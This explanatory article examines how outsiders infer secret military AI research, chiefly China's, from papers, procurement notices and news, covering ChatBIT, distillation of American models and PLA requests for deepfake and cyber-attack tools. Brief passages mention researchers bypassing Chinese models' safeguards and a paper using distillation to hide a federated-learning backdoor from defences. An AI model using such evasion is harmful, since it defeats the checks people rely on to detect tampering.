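# Can Secret Government AI Research Be Seen in Open Publications?

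## What is government AI research, and what public traces does it leave?

Government AI research is work on artificial intelligence that a state body carries out, pays for or commissions. It covers weather forecasting and tax-fraud detection as well as drone control and signals intelligence. States publish some of the results and withhold others. Outsiders who want to know what a government is working on study papers, patents, purchasing notices, news reports and satellite pictures. Analysts call this open-source monitoring, where "source" means a source of information, not software code. They have studied China most closely. Its researchers publish more AI papers than any other country's, and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have put thousands of purchasing notices online.

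### Who does the work, and who pays

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international rulebook for research statistics, distinguishes organisations that perform research from those that fund it. It sorts performers into four sectors (business, government, higher education and private non-profit) and adds the rest of the world only as a source of funding. Government-linked research cuts across these sectors because it includes everything a state body performs, funds or commissions. It therefore covers work that a university laboratory or start-up does under state contract, as well as work by a military academy.

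Purchasing notices show how varied the organisations doing this work in China are. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. All three work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University that produces much of the data in this field. Some winners are state-owned, such as China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes military electronics. CETC runs dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes, and many institutes of this type have little public profile. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts. The "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities with deep ties to the arms industry, won 114, and ordinary civilian universities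 also won some. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that report no state ownership. This classification relies on the companies' own descriptions of themselves, and McFaul and colleagues think many of these companies almost certainly have indirect ties to the state.

American defence bodies also pay outsiders. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research-funding agency, advanced self-driving car technology by holding competitions for outside teams.

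Most papers name their authors' institutions, but not all name who paid for the work. A paper by a professor with navy funding can therefore look like any other professor's paper.

### One project, from idea to use

Suppose a navy wants software that can find ships in satellite images and tell a destroyer from a tanker. This example is invented, but most of the project's stages have well-documented real counterparts.

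A government AI project begins as a line in a research plan or a grant application. Hardly any of this reaches the public, though a funding agency may list the grant by title, or an officer may argue in a military journal that the fleet needs such an AI tool.

Then a university group collects several thousand labelled images, trains a neural network on them, and measures how many ships it finds and how many false alarms it raises. Academics need publications, so this stage tends to leave the most public traces, such as a preprint, a conference paper, a student's thesis, or some code. The military sometimes publishes at this stage too. A Pentagon unit designed xView, a dataset of satellite images, and CSET's report *Measuring AI Development* credits it with stimulating computer vision research on such images. If the group or a commercial partner wants to own the method, it files a patent application,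 which most patent offices publish about 18 months later.

A navy that wants a prototype may publish a request for proposal (RFP), which invites bids for a product or project. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found many requests for technology to detect American naval vessels on and under the sea. Most of the RFPs had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which fit experiments better than finished equipment. The winning firm then has to hire, and an advertisement for a remote-sensing engineer with a security clearance reveals the job's location and the skill it requires.

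When the navy awards a contract, it may post a notice with the winner's name and perhaps the price (about a quarter of the notices in McFaul and colleagues' set had no price). The public record often ends there. A supplier that performs well on a public tender can get later work through invitation-only or single-supplier contracts, which the public never sees.

In January 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study of how AI could direct weapons in automated "kill webs" during combat at sea. Six days later, according to *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* (Chin, 2025), the PLA announced that the university had won a contract to put the idea into practice. A military buyer would need more than six days to read a paper, write a tender and choose a winner, so the purchase was almost certainly under way before the paper came out. Public traces show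 when something was published, not when it was done, so they can put the stages of a project in the wrong order or make years of work appear to have taken a week.

Deployment leaves physical traces more than written ones, such as a new ground station, exercise footage with a screen in the background, or a parade. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes how China's September 2025 parade prominently featured unmanned ground vehicles, drones and autonomous combat aircraft. A parade can't show ship-recognition software, though, and a navy could use it for years without outsiders noticing.

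Buildings reveal only large projects. A ship detector can be trained on a few chips in a university server room, but a state that wants to train the largest models needs a data centre, with power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Analysts measure the size of such sites by their compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI systems. To compare sites with different hardware, they convert compute into H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. Governments can also watch each other with national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and interception, and don't need the observed state's cooperation. Where a treaty or an inspecting body requires a state to report its activity, what it reports is called declared activity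 and the rest is called undeclared.

### Activity, capability and use

Ten papers on ship detection are evidence of research activity, but they do not establish a technical capability, such as a model that reliably finds ships in cloudy images outside its training data. A navy that owns such a model may still lack a system in military use, which also requires trained operators, a steady supply of fresh images, and commanders who act on the results.

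People often treat evidence of one of these as evidence of the next. This mistake is especially easy to make with an RFP, which describes a capability in detail but shows only that a military unit wanted it, not that anyone delivered it. Probasco and colleagues therefore treat their documents as evidence of the PLA's priorities and ambitions.

An organisation can also be highly capable and publish little. By Stanford HAI's count, companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, but companies working without academic partners wrote only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 17 in 2021. Ranking organisations by their most-cited papers would not have shown where the strongest models were coming from. For this reason, CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* warns against treating paper counts as a measure of technological leadership, especially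 in fields where militaries or companies dominate and publication is less common.

One partial remedy is to compare paper counts with results on benchmarks, which are standard tests that different groups run on their systems. CSET does this in *Measuring AI Development*. If papers on ship detection triple while the best score on a common set of images stays flat, activity has grown without an improvement in published capability. This comparison works only for groups that report their scores.

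### Why an outsider may see nothing

If an analyst searches for the navy's project and finds no trace of it, the project may not exist. The navy may have decided that human analysts do the job well enough.

Alternatively, the navy may be concealing the work by classifying it and forbidding the researchers to publish. Concealment can also be partial. In selective publication, an institute might publish its general detection method but withhold its results on warships because of what they would reveal.

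It is just as possible that nobody reported the work. Engineers at a contractor might spend four months tuning a model, deliver it and move on to the next job without writing a paper, because they had no reason to write one even though no rule prevented it. "Undisclosed programme" covers both unreported and concealed work, since the existence or scope of either is not public. The two look the same from outside, but only concealment is evidence of what a government wants to hide.

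Lastly, a record may be public but inaccessible to the analyst. It may be in a language the analyst does not read, or in a journal the database leaves out. The RFPs that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer accessible online. For research papers, the most important example is China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the largest database of Chinese-language scholarly work. CSET once included CNKI in its collection, and CSET's *Counting AI Research* explains that counts with and without it can differ. The current version of the collection no longer lists CNKI as a source. The *Documentation* of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's public data project, says that ETO and many other organisations outside China have lost access to many China-based journals.

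Two rates separate what a government withholds from what an observer misses. The disclosure rate is the share of a government body's research that appears in any public record. The coverage rate is the share of that disclosed research that a given database includes or a given analyst finds. Suppose the navy's laboratories complete 100 projects, 40 of them leave some public trace, and the analyst's database includes 30 of those 40. The disclosure rate is 40%, the coverage rate is 75%, and the analyst sees traces of 0.40 × 0.75 = 30% of the projects.

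If the visible number drops from 30 to 20 the following year, the navy may have tightened its rules, or the database may have lost a publisher. Analysts can check the second explanation by comparing databases. They can't check the disclosure rate this way, because calculating it requires the total, which the government has not revealed. ETO says it has no way of knowing how much "hidden" research exists, or how different its data would look with that research included.

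### How analysts find and count AI papers

Bibliometrics is the measurement of research by counting and linking publications, authors, institutions and citations. To study AI research this way, ETO merges several databases into a collection of over 280 million articles and removes the duplicates. It then has to identify which articles concern AI, a subject with no agreed definition. To do this, ETO trained language models on papers from arXiv, a preprint repository where authors tag their work by subject, and ran them on every article since 2010 with an English title or abstract. Finally, ETO matches the authors' stated affiliations to institutions, and the institutions to countries.

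Keyword search is simpler but finds far fewer AI papers. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) tested about 100 terms on papers whose subject they already knew. The terms found 43% of the AI papers, while a trained model found 85%. The list worked best on papers from 2019, the year it was written, and steadily worse on earlier ones, because the field's vocabulary had changed.

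The choice of method also affects how countries compare. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) applied four methods to the same 72 million publications and got totals between 1.7 and 2.7 million AI papers. Only about 595,000 papers appeared in all four sets. The American share stayed between 13 and 14%, while the Chinese share ranged from 35% to 44%. Such choices can even change which country appears to lead. CSET found that American researchers had produced more of the highly cited work in machine learning from 2018 to 2022, while the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, using a different database, search method and counting rule, found that Chinese researchers had.

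Affiliations are the weak point in publication data for studying governments. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024 and could not assign a country to 39% of them. China accounted for 17.8% of the total, or about 29% of the papers with a known country. Among Chinese papers with a known type of institution, 25.1% came from government bodies. That figure is based on where authors work, regardless of who funded the work, so a university's study under PLA contract would count as academic. ETO does not link sub-organisations to their parents, so a conglomerate like CETC can appear in the data as many small, unrelated institutes.

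## How much military AI research appears in open papers?

China's security forces published about 55,000 AI papers between 2010 and 2019, nearly all in Chinese. Murdick, Chou and colleagues counted them for CSET in *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (2021). The study is now dated because its data stop almost three years before ChatGPT came out, and CSET's current collection lacks CNKI, which held most of the papers. But it shows how much a military can publish without outsiders knowing what share of its research they are seeing.

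### A decade of papers, counted

In October 2020 the authors searched CNKI and three worldwide databases (Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph and Web of Science). They looked for researchers who worked for the PLA, the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, or the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that deals with riots, terrorism and disasters. They assigned a paper to one of these organisations if at least one author worked there.

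Murdick and colleagues used the affiliations that authors stated and did not check for second jobs. They also left out research that the security forces funded but did not co-write. However, they included medical research, so a paper by an army doctor who trained a network to read X-rays would count. Security-force researchers at hospitals and other medical bodies co-wrote 12% of the AI papers.

Of the AI papers, 51,602 (93%) were available only in CNKI. The other 3,734 appeared elsewhere, mostly in English. An analyst who read no Chinese would have missed about nine in ten papers but almost none of the subjects, as measured by research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite outside work. The security forces had CNKI papers in 1,690 AI-related clusters and had also published in English in all but one of them. Their English papers covered another 742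 clusters.

From 2017 to 2019 the forces' AI papers increased by an average of 18% a year, while their papers on all subjects fell by about 3% a year. Much of that fall probably occurred because the databases did not yet include all the recent papers, so it is weak evidence of tightening secrecy. The same databases showed the whole world's papers falling by just under 2% a year, at a time when world scientific output was growing.

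About 13,000 of the CNKI papers belonged to clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers concerned AI. The rest applied AI in fields such as medicine or materials science. The 13,000 divide up like this:

| Organisation | Computer vision | Language | Robotics | General and other AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Ground Force and other PLA bodies | 2,963 | 283 | 304 | 3,190 |
| PLA Air Force | 650 | 14 | 45 | 1,217 |
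| PLA Navy | 628 | 26 | 123 | 1,122 |
| PLA Rocket Force | 603 | 7 | 54 | 696 |
| Ministry of Public Security | 470 | 47 | 9 | 285 |
| People's Armed Police | 189 | 6 | 11 | 151 |

Most of the forces wrote about problems close to their own work. Rocket Force researchers studied how a missile can find its position from the stars, and how missile defences can pick out a warhead among decoys. Navy researchers worked on radar signals and on detecting objects underwater, and police researchers studied faces, gaits and fingerprints. The armed police unexpectedly specialised in steganography, which is hiding messages inside images.

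Less than 3% of these papers were about language. An analyst using them in 2020 to predict what the PLA would want from AI would probably not have guessed that its researchers would soon be adapting large language models. That is partly because the models barely existed yet, but it still suggests caution about using old publications to predict later research.

The table omits the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, because Murdick and colleagues found only 21 papers from its researchers in CNKI between January 2005 and June 2020. The ministry may conceal its research, buy it from others or do very little. Murdick and colleagues go further about the armed police, suggesting that because this force publishes less than the Ministry of Public Security, it probably keeps a larger fraction of its research private. This inference works only if the two do similar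 amounts of research, and nobody outside them knows whether they do.

The authors' main caveat is that every organisation in the table has "some unknown mix of openly discussed and undisclosed projects". The counts therefore don't show what share of its projects each organisation disclosed, which could have been 80% or 8%. The authors also think that researchers most likely avoid discussing specific applications in public. The authors did not try to judge the papers' quality.

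### Why a secretive army publishes

A military with much to hide still has reasons to publish tens of thousands of papers. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies Chinese nuclear strategy, gives two in ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, an interview about her book of the same name. First, armed forces have to teach their people. Until at least about ten years ago, some Chinese bookshops sold the books the PLA used to teach its students about almost every aspect of warfare. Second, a weapon deters only if the adversary knows something about it, so a state that relies on deterrence has to reveal some of what it has and how it might use it.

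Publishing for teaching produces a lot of material on general methods and doctrine. Publishing for deterrence gives a state a reason to look capable, so some of what foreigners read may be meant for them. Cunningham also lists what she will never find in open sources, including China's actual war plans and the exact specifications of its weapons.

### What close reading adds

More recent studies have examined fewer papers more closely. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025. They drew on 16 Chinese journals in which PLA researchers often publish on AI, building the list by following leads from sources they had already found. They also went through the publications of one college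 at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Many journals did not offer full texts online, so for some articles they had only an abstract or summary.

They found that most of this research serves the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. PLA researchers wrote about spotting small targets from drones, recognising radar jamming, guiding missiles and dividing tasks within a swarm. The researchers were also fairly open about problems, such as a shortage of realistic combat data and officers who do not understand AI. Chinese defence experts had written openly about their own side's difficulties before, in the 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on.

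There was much less evidence of use. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of faster battlefield decisions and cooperation between autonomous machines, with no concrete applications or results. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that university researchers were testing swarm software on real aircraft, with one operator controlling more than 200 drones, though these were still tests. Logistics had the best evidence of use, with Chinese media describing AI in army warehouses in some detail. But the journals carried far fewer papers on logistics than on weapons, so someone who read only the journals would have underrated this application.

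Wang and colleagues argue that the journals they studied are representative because the research in them matches the PLA's publicly stated goals. This argument is weak because research that a military chooses to publish would match its public goals whether or not it was also doing other research in secret.

Wang and colleagues are more cautious in explaining why the PLA publications contained little about AI causing a conflict to escalate, helping to spread weapons of mass destruction or escaping human control. They suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested in these topics, may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or may leave them to civilians. A simpler possibility is that the result depends on which publications one reads. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read about 370 articles on military theory that the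 newspaper PLA Daily published in 2023, and found PLA writers discussing both unintended escalation and loss of human control.

There is a lot to read even on nuclear weapons, where one would expect the most secrecy. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, both civilian and military, that *The New York Times* published in November 2026. The newspaper's chief China correspondent, Chris Buckley, read the studies and interviewed experts and former US officials. His main finding was that Chinese researchers worry AI could help American forces find and destroy China's missiles in a first strike. China's deterrent depends on enough of those missiles surviving to hit back.

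Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut the American nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The figure made headlines, but Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* points out that it is a scenario. It is also a Chinese estimate of an American process, so it is better evidence of what worries Chinese officers than of how Washington would decide. Other studies examined how AI could help China's own ballistic and hypersonic missiles get past defences.

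Buckley selected studies as a journalist does, for what they reveal about a question. Such a selection can show that a fear exists among military researchers, but not how many share it or whether the leadership does. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) adds that the review contains no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones. Cunningham's point about deterrence is also relevant, because a state that wants to justify a larger arsenal has some reason to let its researchers say in public that the present one is vulnerable. The published accounts don't suggest that the studies appeared for this reason, but the texts alone can't rule it out.

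### Papers about copying American models

The third review concerns distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but OpenAI, for example, forbids customers to build competing models from its outputs. In April 2026 the White House alleged industrial-scale campaigns to distil American systems. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of publicly accessible Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Cheung chose the papers for their subject and does not say how many other distillation papers a search would find, so we can't tell from them how common this kind of military work is.

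Some of the papers are hard to dismiss because the researchers describe their own work, and there is little reason to doubt them. Members of a PLA unit, possibly part of the Rocket Force, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train small models that summarise computer code almost as well as GPT-3.5 does. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counter-terrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, distilled another OpenAI model.

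Cheung's interpretation sometimes goes further than the papers support. Cheung presents a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as a case where researchers explicitly aimed to conceal a model's origins. Judging by its title and Cheung's own endnote, the paper is about planting a backdoor in federated learning, in which many computers jointly train one model. Distillation is used there to weaken the signs of tampering that a defence would look for, which hides sabotage rather than the origin of a copied model. Three other endnotes seem to be mixed up with one another. The claim about removing watermarks, for instance, cites a paper on classifying text with limited hardware. None of this refutes the main finding, but few readers outside China can check such a review against the Chinese originals, so mistakes like these are easy to pass on.

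The evidence is also dated. Cheung estimates that one to two years pass between the work and its publication, so the papers describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung concludes that Chinese capabilities are at least as advanced as the papers show. This is reasonable for technique, since whoever distilled GPT-3.5 in 2024 can presumably do at least as much now. But a published experiment doesn't show that the PLA has put the technique into service.

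The papers also don't establish whether leading Chinese companies copied American models. A team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got past the safeguards of several Chinese models and asked them about their origins. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Anthropic's Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its maker. Distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, would produce such answers, but so could ordinary training on web pages full of chatbot transcripts. Companies that broke another firm's terms of use would also have good reason not to publish a paper about it.

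### The Llama case

ChatBIT is probably the best-known military AI system that outsiders discovered by reading papers. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reported on 1 November that researchers linked to the PLA had built it from Llama, a language model that Meta lets anyone download. The paper describing ChatBIT had six authors from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

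The researchers built ChatBIT from a version of Meta's Llama, introduced in early 2023, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained it further on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online to answer questions about military matters and help with intelligence work based on public sources. They also compared it with Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama. In one test, they asked both models about the US Army Research Laboratory, and ChatBIT gave a correct, detailed answer while Vicuna answered incorrectly.

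Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, found related work elsewhere in the defence industry. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC combined Llama 2 with a second AI system that learned by trial and error, and used the pair to jam enemy radar in a simulated air battle. Llama chose the general approach and the other system made quick adjustments. Their scores rose by roughly 25 to 31%. A research institute of the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

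Together these papers showed that PLA researchers had obtained Llama and modified it, although Meta's licence prohibits military use. They also showed that military institutes and arms companies had both moved from writing about language models to running experiments with them. The papers are very strong evidence for these points because the people who did the work described it themselves.

The papers did not show whether anyone used the results. The ChatBIT paper did not state whether the model was in service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. Its researchers argued that it was ready for tasks such as answering military questions and analysing a situation, but developers often say this about their own prototypes. The evaluation supported the claim only weakly because it relied on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference text. A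 model can score well on both and still be useless to an intelligence officer. The AVIC result came from a simulation, with scores that its researchers had defined, so it doesn't show how well the method would work against a real radar.

Cheung nonetheless writes in one heading that Llama-based models have been "deployed" for predictive policing and electronic warfare, but the text under it describes researchers studying these uses. Anyone who read only the heading would mistake experiments for systems already in use.

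The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, made a similar mistake earlier, in 2024, when it reported on a paper by researchers at a PLA university who had used a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu. According to Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, the "military AI" in the story did not exist, and the researchers had only typed prompts and recorded the answers, which any member of the public could have done. By the newsletter's account, the report cost Baidu HK$36 billion in market value.

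ChatBIT was at least a real model. My best guess from the published record is that it remained a research project, but the papers can't confirm or rule that out. Later evidence points to Chinese models instead of Llama. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that PLA Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on an AI system powered by DeepSeek. A named unit working with a supplier is closer to use than anything in the Llama papers, though it doesn't establish what the unit does with the system.

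### North Korea

Analysts can check China's papers against many other sources, but they have very few for North Korea, which does not post military tenders online and whose companies publish little that a foreigner could verify. Outsiders therefore know its AI research largely through its scientific journals and state media. Hyuk Kim, then at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, used such sources for *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, which the website 38 North published in January 2024. He found that North Korean scientists had written about nuclear reactor safety, checking whether people wore masks properly during the pandemic, and machine learning for a wargame simulation. Some had worked with scholars abroad, including in China.

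Only the wargame paper has an obvious military use. It shows that someone in North Korea understood the method and thought it worth applying to combat, but not whether the army ever ran the program. An analyst studying China could then look for a contract or a supplier. For North Korea, the paper is often the only evidence, so it is easy to infer too much from a single publication.

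## What do purchasing records show that papers do not?

An analyst who finds a worrying paper from China can often look next for a purchasing notice. The notice can show who is paying for a project and what the buyer wants it for, details that papers often leave out. It shows very little about whether the product worked.

### Why a secretive army advertises

For decades, the PLA largely bought quietly from a small group of state-owned arms conglomerates it already knew. But these conglomerates have struggled to develop the AI and networking technology that the PLA now wants, according to Probasco and colleagues, while commercial firms and civilian universities have become good at it. Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion, which dates from 2007, aims to bring their expertise into the armed forces. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China, which DefenseScoop (2025) quotes, describes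 the policy as a chance for the PLA to put recent private-sector AI advances into military systems.

Before it can bid and set a price, a company that has never sold to the PLA needs to know that the job exists and what the product has to do. Probasco and colleagues think the need for new suppliers at least partly explains why the PLA wrote so explicitly about subjects it usually keeps quiet, such as cyberattacks and satellite warfare.

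Companies have good reasons to bid for military contracts. Registered military suppliers can get subsidies and a better reputation, and follow-on contracts can be more profitable than civilian sales. McFaul and colleagues found 3,789 organisations that had bid for at least one AI-related contract. The real number is probably higher, since each notice lists at most three bidders.

Many PLA requests, though, require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes new start-ups. Probasco and colleagues point out that the rule isn't universal. Their evidence is that the PLA asked for models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023. This evidence is weak because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so an older firm could have bid for the job and installed them.

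### From request to award

Nearly all the requests in CSET's collection took one of four forms. Buyers announce a planned purchase with a disclosure of procurement intent, invite bids with a procurement announcement or an open tender, and ask sellers for prices with a request for quotations. CSET uses "RFP" (request for proposals) for all four, so a single purchase could produce more than one RFP.

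A purchase request describes what the product must do, sometimes in numbers. One PLA buyer wanted cameras that could detect a person or a small drone from more than three kilometres away and a vehicle from more than ten. A request may also give a budget, a deadline and conditions for bidders.

Once the PLA has chosen a seller, it may publish a winning-bid announcement. It also announces a few of its sole-source purchases, which are made from a single supplier without competition.

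Award notices name the supplier but sometimes describe the product only vaguely. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, won almost $700,000 for the design and verification of "a Certain Model Algorithm". A subsidiary of a state-owned missile maker won a contract for a ground control simulator for "a Certain Type of UAV", meaning a drone. Requests describe the product in detail but don't name who will make it, so an analyst who can match a request to its award learns both.

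| | Research paper | Request | Award notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Sometimes | Yes | Usually |
| Who does the work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Technical content | Method and results | Requirements | Title or short description |
| Money | Rarely | Often a budget | Price in about three-quarters |
| Does it work? | Researchers' own tests | No | No |

### What the PLA asked for

Probasco and colleagues found their 9,000 requests within a larger set of procurement documents, using a method that McFaul and colleagues had developed for award notices. In the original version, McFaul and colleagues used a broad list of Chinese keywords to find candidates. They then classified the candidates in two ways, by matching their titles against a second set of keywords and by using GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, to check each notice against a written definition of "AI-related". A person resolved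 any disagreements between the two results.

The definition was broad, covering any purchase that *may* involve AI-enabled systems, as well as chips, autonomous vehicles and data collection. The title keywords included "data", "server" and "analysis". Virtual-reality equipment and data storage could therefore count as AI-related, so the 9,000 requests are not a count of AI projects. The definition also excluded medical systems, while Murdick and colleagues included medical papers, so the requests and the papers are not directly comparable.

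GPT-4.1-mini also translated the requests into English and extracted the main details. Probasco and colleagues then read a large subset and checked the translations against the original Chinese. Their study covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They left most requests about robots, vehicles, satellites and chips for later work.

The requests were much more concrete than the PLA's papers about how commanders might use AI. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of faster battlefield decisions in PLA publications, but PLA buyers wanted software to predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. These are only requests, but they show that somebody in the PLA had moved from discussing such systems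 to trying to buy them.

Buyers were also specific about psychological warfare. One asked for a deepfake system that could replace the faces and heads of people in videos, with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also asked for tools to detect deepfakes.

Buyers wanted AI to identify submarines from sonar data. They also wanted forecasts of underwater temperature and maps of salinity. Such forecasts help fishermen and marine scientists, but they also help sonar operators, because temperature layers affect how sound travels through water.

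Some requests suggest purposes that a paper would be unlikely to mention. One was for AI to test the strength of several encryption methods. It mentioned MISTY, probably a reference to a standard that Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones, but the PLA could also use the tool to test its own encryption.

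The authors had to make many such judgements. The Chinese word for "target" in a request about space may mean something to shoot at or an object to observe, and an "algorithm" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics with no AI. Requests for network maintenance seldom mentioned AI. The authors generally included the doubtful cases, and they assumed that requests about the sea had a military or security purpose because the buyer was the PLA. They are therefore more likely to have overstated than understated the PLA's interest in military AI within the areas they covered.

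The collection's omissions may be more important. It contains no classified documents, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, which the PLA has usually bought from state-owned firms without open competition. An analyst can't infer from these omissions that the PLA isn't putting AI into its missiles or fighter aircraft.

The authors also chose not to count the requests by technique or military task, because some were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks at once. This was sensible, but when they report "many" requests about finding submarines and "several" about satellite orbits, readers can't tell whether "many" means 30 or 300. Nobody can easily check, because the requests are no longer online and the authors withheld references to individual documents.

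### Suppliers that papers miss

Award notices are better than papers at showing who works for the PLA. A drone maker can sell to the PLA for years without publishing any research, but an award notice will name it.

McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one AI-related contract, and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. They searched each organisation's website and business registration for its age, owners, location and capital. When a subsidiary named its parent, they credited the parent with the contract, which avoids the problem that ETO's publication data has with conglomerates like CETC.

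Two-thirds of the 243 suppliers without declared state ownership were founded after 2010. One of them, the drone maker Chengdu JOUAV, won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment. The satellite-data company PIESAT won several, including one worth $222,111 for a virtual training system for drones.

The notices also revealed military work at universities that outsiders had considered fairly safe partners. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker rates Chinese universities by the risk that their research will help the military. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, 14 were rated "medium" or "low", and eight were not in the tracker. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which was not in the tracker, won a contract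 for prototype navigation hardware for swarms.

Newcomers did not receive most of the money. State-owned firms won contracts worth $242.9 million, against $100.8 million for firms without declared state ownership. Research institutes inside the state-owned conglomerates won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, about a quarter of the value of all the priced contracts in the collection.

The 2,090 notices with prices total only $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 per contract, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. McFaul and colleagues therefore don't claim that their sample represents everything the PLA buys. They also didn't examine the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract, so they may have missed some of the least-known suppliers.

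The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20% (the study gives 16%, apparently an error). The authors conclude that the PLA bought significantly more AI, but the number of notices would also rise if the PLA bought the same amount and published more of its awards.

They also found that private firms, state-owned firms and research institutions each won a little over 60% of the contracts for which they appeared as bidders. They take this as a sign that state-owned firms face real competition. However, all 338 organisations were in the sample because they had won at least twice, which raises every group's success rate. The notices also omit many losing bids. A fair comparison would need to include organisations that kept bidding and never won.

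### DeepSeek and Qwen in the 2026 records

CSET's two collections end in December 2024, before DeepSeek became famous outside China. More recent notices appear in a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) describes the 50-page report as concentrating on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. PLA purchasing is a side issue in the report, but the committees use it to help argue that these models are a security concern.

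IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes three purchasing requests. In October 2024, a PLA buyer wanted to run the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network and adapt them for local use. In January 2026, the PLA sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. A notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where staff practise attacking and defending computers. The buyer wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

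These notices are good evidence that PLA units wanted particular commercial models for particular jobs, which is hard to learn from papers. They don't show how common such purchases are, because the committees were making a case against Chinese models and had reason to pick striking examples. The committees also did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

The website ChinaTechNews dropped the distinction almost at once. Its version of the story, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), said the military was "actively using" the models. According to a disclaimer, software had rewritten a news agency's story and no human editor had reviewed the result.

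The committees also reported that people associated with a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company. The purchasing record supports this a little, since it shows that the PLA had wanted Zhipu's models since at least 2024. But the committees did not say what the visitors discussed.

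### From "asked for" to "has"

How much we can infer about capability from a request depends mostly on how hard the product is to make. Many of the PLA's requests for base security were strikingly similar and listed number-plate readers, face-recognition cameras and entry gates. Companies already sell all of these, so a unit that asked for them probably has them by now. A unit that asked for DeepSeek on a military server probably has that too, because the model is free to download. The main doubt is whether it is any good at "intelligent penetration".

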